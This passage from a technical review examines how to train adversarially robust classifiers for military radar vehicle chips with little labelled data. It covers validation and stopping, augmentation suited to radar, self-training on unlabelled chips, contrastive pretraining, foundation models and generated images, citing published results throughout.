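Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 2%, to choose when to stop training. They reached 53.1% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 53.3% they got by using the test set to choose. In a dataset with ten classes of 80 chips each, about the size of SAMPLE, holding out 16 chips per class removes 20% of the training data. If error follows a power law with an exponent of 0.415, as in the invented example above, losing that fifth raises a robust error of 40% to about 44%.

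The 160 held-out chips also give a noisy measure of robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three checkpoints from one run that had similar robust accuracy. Each was the only one of the three to misclassify about 9% of the test images, so any two checkpoints disagreed on at least 18%. With 18% disagreement, the measured difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 3.3 points on 160 images and 1.3 on 1,000. A hold-out of 160 would usually reveal a fall of 8 points, but could not reliably pick the better of two checkpoints 2 points apart.

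Cross-validation uses the chips more efficiently. The trainer divides them into five parts, trains five networks that each leave out a different part, and after every epoch records each network's robust accuracy on the part it left out. The average of the five curves draws on all 800 chips, which reduces the standard error to about 1.5 points. The trainer then trains a final network on all 800 chips and stops at the epoch where the average curve peaked. The final network's own peak may come at a somewhat different epoch, because it has 25% more data than each of the five. The procedure takes six training runs, but six runs on 800 chips of 128 × 128 pixels need only about 1.5 times the computation of a single CIFAR-10 run with the same kind of network and number of epochs.

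A fixed schedule needs no validation images if the trainer already knows how long to train. Rice and colleagues tested one using adversarial training with one-step attacks, which take less computation than multi-step attacks. The learning rate rose and then fell to zero over 50 epochs, and the final network had a robust accuracy of 46.8%, slightly above the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run. But they warn that too few epochs leave the network undertrained and too many bring the overfitting back. A schedule borrowed from CIFAR-10 is unlikely to have the right length, because 200 epochs are about 78,000 updates on CIFAR-10 but only 1,250 on 800 chips.

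For a dataset of this size, a sensible plan is to use cross-validation to choose the training length, then train on all the chips with a fixed schedule and weight perturbation. The perturbation reduces the harm if the chosen length is slightly wrong. In Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the last checkpoint was 0.7 points below the best with perturbation and 8.4 points below without it. The support for this plan comes from arithmetic and results on much larger datasets, so it still needs to be tested on vehicle chips.

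How the trainer divides the chips matters as much as the number of parts. A random split puts near-copies of the training chips in the held-out part, where robust accuracy could keep rising after it has started to fall on new views. Holding out whole blocks of azimuth, such as five 14° sectors in SAMPLE, avoids this, and holding out whole vehicles is better when each class has several. Scores on the held-out blocks will underestimate the final network's robust accuracy, because that network will have trained on those angles, but the trainer needs the scores only to find when robust accuracy peaks.

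### Choosing the checkpoint on the test set

Choosing a checkpoint by its test score instead of a validation score inflates the reported robust accuracy, because the best test score is partly luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally robust and any two disagree on 18% of images. The best of them will score about 2.4 points above its true robust accuracy on SAMPLE's 539 test chips, but only about half a point above it on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

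Dong, Xu and colleagues chose their best checkpoints this way, so the "best" figures in their rows of the table are probably slightly too high, while the "last" figures are unaffected. This practice inflates results more when the test set is small. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* lists a similar problem among the main weaknesses of MSTAR research: researchers know the test images in advance, which influences how they tune their methods and biases the results.

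### Which augmentations suit radar chips

Augmentation alters training images in ways that should not change their class, and it can greatly improve robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues' network, trained on CIFAR-10 without weight averaging, reached 42.3% robust accuracy with no augmentation and 53.7% when they shifted each image by up to four pixels.

Small shifts also suit radar images because they keep the bright points and the shadow in the same arrangement. *Deep Learning for Target Classification from SAR Imagery* (2017) crops random 96 × 96 patches from 100 × 100 MSTAR chips, which gives 25 possible positions and fills the edges with real ground instead of black padding. According to *Sparse Signal Models for Data Augmentation in Deep Learning ATR* (2020), shifts of less than a pixel require interpolation of the complex-valued image, matched to the sensor, so a dataset without phase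 information cannot support them properly.

Mirroring needs more care, because the radar supplies its own illumination. In MSTAR chips, the shadow lies above the vehicle, on the side away from the radar. Flipping a chip top to bottom puts the shadow on the near side, which never happens in images with MSTAR's orientation. A left-right flip keeps the shadow on the far side and shows a mirror-image vehicle seen from the mirrored angle. This is reasonable for a nearly symmetrical vehicle, but wrong for one with a fuel drum or a large hatch on one side. *A Survey on SAR ship classification using Deep Learning* (2025) reports that researchers commonly use both flips on ship images. *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar* (2025), which covers small radars that do not form SAR images, swaps left and right but never up and down, because the ground is always below.

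Rotating a chip turns the shadow away from the direction set by the radar's position. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) therefore allows only small rotations on MSTAR. Even a small rotation does not imitate a real turn of the vehicle, which would change its bright points. The 2020 paper on sparse signal models creates new poses more realistically, by modeling how each bright point persists over a limited range of azimuth and using this to compute views from nearby angles. The paper reports a significant improvement in ordinary recognition, but the effect on robust accuracy would need a separate test.

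Ready-made augmentation packages designed for photographs are a poor default for radar images. *A Task-Driven and Quality-Assured Agent Framework for SAR Data Generation* (2026) considers RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix insufficient for radar by themselves, partly because image transformations may alter shadows, layover and bright points. *FACTUAL* nevertheless applied RandAugment, a random selection of generic changes, to MSTAR. Rebuffi and colleagues found that two of the changes RandAugment can select, inverting the brightness and reducing the number of brightness levels, lowered robust accuracy even on photographs. On a radar chip, inversion would turn the shadow bright and the strongest reflections dark. CutMix could paste one vehicle's shadow beside another vehicle. Its benefit shrank to half a point on SVHN, where an image may contain several digits.

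Flipping an infrared chip left to right can put a hot exhaust on the wrong side of the vehicle, even though the chip has no radar shadow to preserve. For any sensor, the trainer should augment the chip before computing the adversarial perturbation, so that the attack targets the image the network receives and stays within the perturbation budget.

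## Adding unlabelled images

Rice and colleagues compared remedies for robust overfitting and found that only adding 500,000 unlabelled images clearly beat early stopping. Unlabelled chips take less work to prepare than labelled ones, because nobody has to identify the vehicle in each one. Whether they can replace labelled chips depends on how labels are used in robust training.

### Stability needs images but no labels

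A classifier can make a robust error in two ways. It can misclassify the unaltered chip, or it can classify that chip correctly and then change its answer under a perturbation. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, use this to bound the robust error:

$$\text{robust error} \ \le\ \text{clean error} + \Pr\left[f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\ \text{for some}\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\right]$$

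The last term measures instability by comparing the classifier's answers with each other rather than with the true labels, so it can be estimated from unlabelled chips. The clean error still needs labels, since a classifier that calls every chip a tank is perfectly stable but wrong on every chip that shows something else.

In adversarially trained networks, most errors under attack usually come from instability, meaning that perturbations change the network's answer. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a CIFAR-10 network with a clean error of 13% and a robust error of 54%, so perturbations must change its answer on at least 41% of images. Unlabelled images could help reduce these errors.

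### Self-training

Carmon and colleagues put the idea into practice with self-training, which has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled chips, without attacks.
2. Use this classifier to label the unlabelled chips. Researchers call its guesses pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network for robustness on all the chips, treating the pseudo-labels as true.

The first step leaves out attacks because the pseudo-labels only have to be right for unaltered chips, and ordinary training gets the highest clean accuracy from a small labelled set. The loss for each chip in the third step is

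$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\right)$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for $x$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. Only the first part of the loss uses the label or pseudo-label. The second part penalises instability, and Carmon and colleagues gave it a weight of $\beta = 6$. The attack inside this loss is essential, because ordinary self-training with the same unlabelled images gave 96.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but zero robust accuracy.

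They also proved that self-training works in the Gaussian model. Suppose that $n_0$ labelled chips are enough for a clean error of at most one third. If $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ is large enough, the same $n_0$ labels bring the robust error down to 0.1% with the help of

$$\tilde n \ \ge\ n_0\cdot 288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n_0}}$$

unlabelled chips. Fully labelled training has the same formula with 4 in place of 288, so the number of chips grows in the same way with the budget and the image size.

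Pseudo-labels can work here even if a third of them are wrong. The average of the sign-flipped chips then contains the true class average at one third of its proper strength, plus noise that shrinks as chips are added. The lower strength alone does no harm, because multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves every decision unchanged. The noise is larger relative to the class average, but using about nine times as many chips compensates for that. In the 64 × 64 example, one labelled chip already gave a clean error of 0.005%, so nearly every pseudo-label would be right. Six unlabelled chips would then be practically as good as six labelled ones, so reaching 1% robust error would take one label instead of seven.

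Uesato and colleagues proved a similar result for one labelled chip and a number of unlabelled chips proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. Zhai and colleagues instead found the direction in which the unlabelled chips vary most. This direction approximates the line between the two class averages, and one labelled chip shows which end is "tank". Their proof assumes more chips than pixels, so their guarantee requires a number of unlabelled chips proportional to $d$, but the method itself may need fewer.

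### Experiments with most labels removed

All three groups tested their methods on photographs. The table shows the robust accuracy they measured after hiding the labels of part of a training set. The attacks differ in strength, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

| Dataset and budget | Labelled / unlabelled images | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images | With every label | Measured by |
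|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4,000 / 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% | Uesato and colleagues |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 1,000 / 60,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% | Uesato and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5,000 / 45,000 | 30.5% | 33.5% | 50.0% | Zhai and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10,000 / 40,000 | 37.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% | Zhai and colleagues |
| SVHN, 4/255 | 73,000 / 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% | Carmon and colleagues |

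The SVHN result with 1,000 labels is the closest to military conditions because it uses 100 labelled images per class. Adding unlabelled images gained 18 of the 20 points that labelling them all would have gained.

Zhai and colleagues gained much less, probably because of the labels their network learned from. At every update, they used the network's current answer for an unaltered image as its label, an approach known as consistency training. Adversarially trained networks have low clean accuracy, only about 61% here with 5,000 labels, so many of those answers were wrong. Self-training avoids this problem by using pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier. Carmon and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same 500,000 unlabelled images and the same kind of network. Consistency training reached 56.5% robust accuracy and self-training 62.5%, against 55.4% for the best earlier network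 trained without the extra images. Uesato and colleagues also found fixed pseudo-labels clearly better on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled images, but no better on SVHN. Their figures in the table come from combining both methods.

A strong attack during training matters for unlabelled images too. When Zhai and colleagues replaced their seven-step attack with a single-step one, clean accuracy rose from 60% to 67% but robust accuracy fell to 0.1%.

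These experiments used more labels than the table suggests. Uesato and colleagues set aside 10,000 images from each training set for validation, more than they used as labelled training images. Carmon and colleagues matched the robust accuracy of training on all 50,000 labels using 8,000 labels and their large unlabelled set, but they had used all 50,000 to select the unlabelled images. Someone with 27 labelled chips per class can't tune a model or filter unlabelled images this well.

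### When pseudo-labels are wrong

Uesato and colleagues tested how much pseudo-label errors matter. They trained ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers on between 500 and 20,000 images, with error rates from 48% down to 7%, and used each classifier to label images for adversarial training. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the error rate rose from 7% to 23%. Even at 48%, robust accuracy was 6.3 points above the best result without unlabelled images. In ordinary training with the same kind of pseudo-labels, each extra percentage point of label error reduced clean accuracy by about 0.8 points. Their explanation is that the unlabelled images mainly help make the network stable, which they can do even when wrongly labelled.

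The labelling error rate for vehicle chips depends on how the unlabelled chips differ from the labelled ones. More views of the same ten MSTAR vehicles would be easy to label, since the best limited-data method reached 96.7% clean accuracy with 25 chips per class. Chips of a second T72 would be more valuable but harder to label, because the networks that Camus and colleagues trained on one T72 recognised another only 72% of the time. Even that 28% error rate is within the range that Uesato and colleagues found tolerable.

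Uneven coverage could push the errors far outside that range. In Shaya's test of uneven depression angles, the network correctly identified 9% of the chips from the ten poorly covered types. Self-training on such chips would teach the new network the wrong label for almost all of them. The trainer should check the pseudo-labels on a few expert-labelled chips from each new angle, site or sensor before using the rest.

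### Images that show none of the classes

An unlabelled archive also contains objects outside the training classes, and self-training assigns each of them to one of those classes. Carmon and colleagues extended their Gaussian theorem to a case where only a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled chips is relevant and the rest are noise. The total number of unlabelled chips needed then grows by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$. If one chip in ten is relevant, self-training needs 100 times as many chips in total, including ten times as many relevant ones.

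Their experiments on photographs were more encouraging. They took unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection of web pictures from which CIFAR-10 also comes, and mixed relevant images with random ones in varying proportions. With 80% relevant images, the benefit was close to that of using only relevant ones, and with 50% it was still noticeable. Completely irrelevant images gave adversarial training almost no benefit but did not harm it, although they did harm a related method that trains on random noise instead of attacks.

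Uesato and colleagues saw larger losses. With 4,000 labels, 32,000 filtered web images raised robust accuracy to 48.6%, compared with 54.1% for the same number of CIFAR-10 images. They then kept all the CIFAR-10 labels and added progressively larger sets of web images, accepting less certain matches as the sets grew. Under their strongest attack, robust accuracy was 52.6% with no extra images, 53.4% with 200,000 and 49.0% with 500,000. They blame the fall on the growing share of images from outside the ten classes. Under a weaker attack, the 200,000 images seemed to add 5 points instead of 0.8. A much deeper network gained more from them, reaching 56.3% under the strongest attack.

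Carmon and colleagues benefited from 500,000 images from the same collection, perhaps because they filtered them differently. They trained a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of these", using random web pictures as examples, and kept the 50,000 images it most confidently assigned to each real class. The two groups also used different losses and settings, so the filter may not explain the whole difference in results. A radar version could use chips of bare ground, buildings and civilian traffic as examples of the extra class.

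### Adversarial contrastive pretraining on MSTAR

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition*, used unlabelled radar chips without pseudo-labels. They first trained a network to compute similar features for a chip and its perturbed version, and only then taught it the vehicle classes. Features are the numbers that a network computes from an image before its final layer turns them into class scores. The pretraining uses two networks and repeats these steps:

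1. Make an altered copy $t(x)$ of a chip $x$ with random crops, flips, blur and colour distortion.
2. Compute the features of this copy with the target network $f$.
3. Use PGD to find the perturbation of the original chip for which the online network $q$ gives the most different features.
4. Update the online network to reduce that difference. The weights of the target network follow as a running average.

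In symbols, with both feature vectors scaled to length 1, the online network's weights $\theta$ solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left\|q_\theta(x+\delta)-f(t(x))\right\|_2^2\right]$$

This pretraining is adversarial training with a feature vector in place of the label. Most contrastive methods also push the features of different images apart. Xu and colleagues left out that step, which cut pretraining on MSTAR to about 17 hours, compared with 25 and 29 hours for two earlier methods. After pretraining, they added a classification layer and trained all the weights on labelled, unperturbed chips.

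The experiment used either all the MSTAR labels or 10% of them, about 27 per class. Attacked accuracy is measured under PGD perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Training method | Clean, all labels | Attacked, all labels | Clean, 10% of labels | Attacked, 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.7% | 2.0% | 77.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial training | 86.2% | 79.1% | 42.8% | 42.6% |
| Adversarial contrastive pretraining | 95.1% | 80.9% | 64.5% | 62.4% |

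With few labels, pretraining appears to beat adversarial training by 20 points under attack, but the attacked accuracies of the two defended networks overstate their white-box robustness. Xu and colleagues computed every perturbation against the ordinary classifier and reused it on the other networks, so the defended networks faced only a transfer attack. One sign of the overstatement is that the adversarially trained network with 10% of the labels lost only 0.1 points at 8/255 and still scored 42.7% when the budget doubled. Another is that ordinary contrastive pretraining, which uses no attacks, reached 29% attacked accuracy with all labels, probably because perturbations designed for one undefended network transferred badly to another.

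With 10% of the labels, the true robust accuracy is at most 62.4% for the pretrained network and at most 42.6% for the adversarially trained one, and either could be more robust. One reason to doubt the pretrained network is that its final training stage changed every weight using only unperturbed chips, so nothing in that stage trained it to remain stable. Another is that, with all labels and a budget of 16/255, it scored 60.7% against 70.0% for adversarial training, even under the transfer attack. Combining pretraining with fast adversarial training did much better, with 97.0% clean accuracy and 95.4% attacked accuracy at 8/255, which makes it the most interesting candidate for a white-box test. Xu and colleagues did not report results for that combination with 10% of the labels.

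The clean accuracies don't depend on the attack, so the rise from 42.8% to 64.5% is firmer evidence, though the cause of the rise is less certain. Xu and colleagues don't say whether the 10% runs used the other 90% of the chips for pretraining. If they didn't, the gain came from the training method rather than extra images. The adversarially trained network may also have needed more training, since 100 epochs on 275 chips in batches of 16 came to only about 1,700 updates, a tenth of the number with the full dataset.

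*FACTUAL* describes a later variant that uses labels during pretraining to pull together the features of clean and perturbed chips of the same class. It reached 99.7% clean accuracy and 89.6% under PGD. This variant helps little when labels are scarce, and the paper mistakenly compares it with a figure of 60.5% for adversarial training, which is Xu and colleagues' result on ships. Their MSTAR result was 79.1%. The remaining 10-point difference may partly reflect a larger network and ten times as many training patches.

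None of these works tried the self-training method of Carmon and colleagues on MSTAR. The experiment would need no new data. A researcher could keep 27 labels per class, pseudo-label the other 2,472 training chips with a good limited-data classifier, train adversarially on the full set and measure robust accuracy with a white-box attack. The results on photographs suggest that robust accuracy would be close to what training with every label achieves, though only for the same ten vehicles.

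### Radar foundation models

A foundation model is a large network that learns general features from a big, mostly unlabelled collection of images, and that others then adapt to their own tasks. Inkawhich (2025), in *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, tested several at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. He started from DINOv2, a network pretrained on web photographs, and continued its training on unlabelled radar images. To test the features, he gave each test chip the label of the training chip with the most similar features. These are the accuracies for the 40 vehicle types of ATRNet-STAR:

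| Pretraining images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Web photographs only (DINOv2) | 38.7% |
| SARATR-X, an earlier radar foundation model | 57.2% |
| DINOv2 plus 110,000 other radar images | 84.1% |
| DINOv2 plus those images and 68,000 unlabelled ATRNet-STAR chips | 96.7% |

Unlabelled chips from the target dataset helped most when labels were scarce. With up to 100 labelled chips per type, the version trained on the unlabelled chips was more than 20 points ahead of the next best model, even after light fine-tuning. With all the labels and full fine-tuning, every model in the table reached about 99%. The random split of ATRNet-STAR inflates these results, because the unlabelled chips include near-copies of the test chips.

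Pretraining can also benefit from images of other classes, perhaps because it doesn't use class labels. Adding the ATRNet-STAR chips of civilian vehicles raised accuracy on the military vehicles of SAMPLE from 59.5% to 72.9% when the training chips were simulated and the test chips were measured. Images from a different sensor helped much less. A model pretrained on about 500 million optical satellite images averaged 25.6% over ten radar tasks, while the same model pretrained on web photographs averaged 30.8%. Inkawhich suspects that a network learns more about scenes than about objects from satellite images.

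All of these figures are clean accuracies. A non-exhaustive search found no attack tests on SARATR-X or other radar foundation models. Good features do not imply robustness. According to *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), pretraining without labels makes networks more resistant to image corruptions, but the DINO method is no safer against adversarial examples than supervised training. The paper also studies attacks on the pretrained network alone that assume no particular task, so an adversary might use a foundation model's public weights to attack a classifier built on it without ever seeing that classifier. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) reports that earlier methods of adding a defence after pretraining all reduced general performance to some extent.

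A safer use for a radar foundation model is to produce pseudo-labels. This requires only clean accuracy from few labels, which these models are good at. Researchers can then adversarially train a separate network on the pseudo-labelled chips and test it with the usual attacks.

### Whether relevant unlabelled images exist

Public radar collections are small compared with the millions or billions of photographs used to train optical models. The largest radar pretraining set Inkawhich describes has about 570,000 images, and most of the datasets in his own collection of 110,000 images show ships. He recommends the free images published by the satellite company Umbra. These would add a great deal of data, but few are likely to show military vehicles. If one chip in a hundred were relevant, then under the Gaussian theorem, training would need 10,000 times as many chips as with a fully relevant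 set, so filtering would matter more than volume. The images are more promising for pretraining, which tolerates other classes better.

Armed forces are in a better position because a working recognition system produces unlabelled chips as a by-product. In the classic design that Zhou and colleagues describe, a separate stage before classification removes false alarms caused by the background. The remaining chips come from the right radar and terrain, and they may show many different vehicles of each class. The number of such chips that armies have stored is not public. Ukraine's 5 million annotated frames suggest that a country at war can collect very large numbers of camera and infrared images.

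Even a large unlabelled archive does not help with a vehicle that has no labelled chips. The classifier in the first step of self-training can only assign the classes it was trained on, so it would label every chip of a new enemy tank as one of those older vehicles. The robust training step would then train the new network to keep predicting those wrong labels under adversarial attack.

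## Adding images made by generative models

A trainer without a suitable archive of unlabelled chips can try to produce one with a generative model, a network that learns from a set of images to generate similar ones. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies as real. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates a new image by starting with pure noise and removing it in steps.

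Adding generated images to the training data has greatly improved robust accuracy on photographs. However, the generators were trained on tens of thousands of real images, far more than most military target datasets contain.

### The recipe

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced the archive in self-training with generated images. They trained a generative model on the same training set as the ordinary classifier, used that classifier to label the generated images, and adversarially trained a new network on a mixture of real and generated images. That last step minimises

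$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,\hat y)\right]$$

where $\hat y$ is the classifier's label for a generated image and $\alpha$ is the share of real images. Some later work skips the labelling by using a generator that takes the class as an input.

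Gowal and colleagues drew a million images from each of five generators trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. These are the robust accuracies at 8/255 for one type of network, with the best mixture for each generator:

| Source of the generated images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.4% |
| Bell curve fitted to each class | 55.4% |
| VDVAE (a variational autoencoder) | 55.5% |
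| BigGAN | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 (another GAN) | 58.2% |
| DDPM (a diffusion model) | 60.7% |

The labels on generated images don't have to be very accurate. Labelling the diffusion images with a classifier of 74.5% clean accuracy, instead of one with 95.7%, lowered robust accuracy by only 2.6 points.

The best mixture of real and generated images depends on the generator. The extremely blurry bell-curve images worked best with 80% real images and did harm when they made up more than half of the mixture. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., 2025) used a much better diffusion model and got the best result with only 10% real images. A trainer with a weak generator should therefore start with a small share of generated images.

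### Progress on CIFAR-10

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept almost the same training procedure but used a newer diffusion model, EDM. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a larger network and more images. Wu, Song and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which compares all parts of an image with each other, and trained it for longer. The table gives each paper's best result at 8/255 under AutoAttack.

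| Work | Generated images | Network parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier network without extra images | None | 267 million | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million | 267 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million | 267 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million | About 365 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |
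| Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025 | 50 million | About 300 million | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The highest figure in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is slightly higher still, at 75.3%. It belongs to a network with the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues', plus a modification called MeanSparse. The network's clean accuracy is 93.6%, which is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel's list comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and covers models published up to 2024, so a newer model may have overtaken this one.

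### What the scaling laws say

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using the features of a network trained on photographs. A lower FID means a closer match. One of their formulas for the loss is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B_q}{D^{b}} + E_q$$

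Here $N$ is the number of network parameters and $D$ the number of generated images. $A$, $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, while $B_q$ and $E_q$ depend on image quality. The last term is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become.

If computing power increases tenfold and the images are good, it is best to make both the network and the dataset about three times larger. With the poorest images, each extra image adds less, so it is best to make the network about five times larger and only double the dataset.

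Wang and colleagues measured the effects of the quantity and quality of generated images separately, with training time fixed. Robust accuracy was 54.4% without them, 55.7% with 50,000, 62.8% with 500,000 and 64.5% with 50 million, so most of the gain came from the first 500,000. With a million images, improving the FID from 35.5 to 2.5 added 5 points, and improving it to 1.8 added only another half a point.

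Even for photographs, a better FID does not guarantee higher robust accuracy. In Gowal and colleagues' comparison, StyleGAN2 had a better FID than the diffusion model but gave lower robust accuracy, perhaps because it had memorised some of its training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) also suggests that image quality may not be the main reason generated images help.

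The scaling laws predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre processors. Part of the limit comes from the test itself. Three team members and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the team's best network got wrong, and their answers suggest that 727 no longer clearly showed the original class.

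The main limitation of these laws for a small dataset is that $D$ counts only generated images. The generators were always trained on 50,000 real images, 5,000 per class, so the laws cannot predict what happens when a generator is trained on 80 real images.

### Why a generator cannot supply missing facts

Suppose a generator is trained on 80 chips of one T72 that carries fuel drums and stands on grass. The chips would be the same whether every T72 carries drums or only this one does, so the generator would learn to draw the same images, and even a million of them would not show which is true. Nor would they show how a T72 without drums appears on radar, or how snow changes the echo.

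This holds for any unknown fact $F$ about the vehicles. Let $S$ be the real training set and $G$ the images from a generator trained only on $S$. Once $S$ is known, $G$ depends only on random numbers, so

$$\Pr[F \mid S, G] = \Pr[F \mid S]$$

In the Gaussian model's 64 × 64 example, averaging four real chips gave a robust error of 23%. A generator fitted to those four chips would use their average as the class template and add the usual noise. Four generated chips then raise the robust error to about 45%, because they add noise but no information about the true template. As the number of generated chips grows, their noise averages out and the error returns to 23%, but never falls below it.

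Generated images nevertheless helped on CIFAR-10, where the generators also had no outside information. This is probably because adversarial training makes poor use of its images. A network that fits its training images almost perfectly can still have an irregular decision boundary between them. Generated images fall in some of those gaps, so training on them smooths the boundary there. Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Robust overfitting lowered robust accuracy by 9 points without generated images and by almost nothing with 500,000.

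Huang and colleagues found further support for this explanation without generating any images. They trained a classifier so that its features for a perturbed image resembled a diffusion model's features for the original. Robust accuracy rose from 55.3% to 57.7% and clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2%, even though the diffusion model had been trained only on CIFAR-10. The 50,000 training images evidently contained useful information that ordinary adversarial training had not extracted.

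A generator could smooth the boundary between views of a vehicle in the same way. How much this helps depends on the gaps between the views. Eight chips spread around a full circle are 45° apart, but a vehicle's bright points can change within a few degrees, so the generator may get them wrong in the views it fills in. SAMPLE's chips are on average less than 1° apart, which leaves much less to fill, but they cover only a 70° sector, so a generator trained on them has no information about the other 290°. If all the chips of a class share one background, the generator will probably copy it, which gives the classifier more examples where it can identify the class from the background instead of the vehicle.

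### What pretraining on other images adds

A generator trained on images outside the target dataset can add information that the dataset lacks. Wang and colleagues tested this on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Robust accuracy was 21.6% in earlier work without generated images, 23.4% with images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet, and 31.3% with images from a generator trained on the full ImageNet.

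This is a favourable case, because TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, which contains many more photographs of the same 200 classes. The military equivalent would be a generator trained on hundreds of extra chips of the same types of tank. Anyone with those chips could also use them directly as training images, so a pretrained generator is most useful when someone else has the data and will share only the model.

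Pretraining on images of other things may still teach a generator how shadows fall or how speckle looks, but cannot show it where a particular tank's bright points are. For optical images, Fokkinga and colleagues report that class-specific diffusion models improved detection of military vehicles in their small set of web photographs.

### Radar generators trained on two to eight chips per class

Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Regularized GAN for Few-Shot SAR Target Recognition*, designed a GAN for very small radar datasets, called Cr-GAN. Its discriminator has a second output that converts a chip into a list of features. The method takes the features $u$ and $v$ of two real chips and mixes them with a random list $K$ of zeros and ones:

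$$z = K\odot u + (1-K)\odot v$$

Each feature in $z$ therefore comes from one of the two chips. The generator turns $z$ into a new chip, and the discriminator converts that chip back into features. One part of the loss penalises any difference between these features and $z$, and another penalises the generator for producing nearly identical chips from different features.

Zhai, Liu and colleagues used 5,000 generated chips, without labels, to pretrain a ResNet-18 classifier by contrastive learning. They then fine-tuned it on the few real chips. These are the clean accuracies on the ten MSTAR classes, averaged over three runs:

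| Source of pretraining chips | 2 real chips per class | 4 real chips per class | 8 real chips per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generated chips | 33.2% | 40.0% | 58.3% |
| DCGAN (a basic GAN) | 36.5% | 51.6% | 68.5% |
| SiT (a diffusion-type model) | 45.5% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Cr-GAN | 47.2% | 60.1% | 71.2% |

Cr-GAN scored 13 to 20 points higher than a classifier that used neither generated chips nor contrastive pretraining, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the generated chips.

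Cr-GAN's lead over SiT with four or eight chips is too small to matter. Its accuracy with eight chips also depended on when GAN training stopped, and was 64.1% after 10,000 updates and 71.2% after 15,000. Zhai, Liu and colleagues seem to have chosen the stopping point on the test set, because the accuracies they used to choose it are identical to their final results. Cr-GAN's lead is clearer on SRSDD, a set of radar images of six types of ship, where it reached 51.6% with eight images per class, compared with 45.8% for the best rival.

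Pretraining the generator had mixed effects. For EDM2, a large diffusion model, the pretrained version did 5 points better on ships with four images per class, but made almost no difference with two and added only about a point with eight. On MSTAR it did slightly worse with two and eight chips per class. (With four, the published comparison is unreliable, because the version without pretraining has the same accuracy as with two, to the second decimal place.)

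A generator isn't necessarily needed for MSTAR either. The classifier in *Crucial Feature Capture and Discrimination for Limited Training Data SAR ATR* was more accurate with five chips per class than Cr-GAN's was with eight. The two works may have selected their chips differently, but the gap suggests that a better classifier can improve accuracy at least as much as generated chips can.

Zhai, Liu and colleagues report no accuracy under attack for Cr-GAN or the methods they compare it with. There is little reason to expect these classifiers to be robust, because neither the pretraining nor the fine-tuning included adversarial perturbations.

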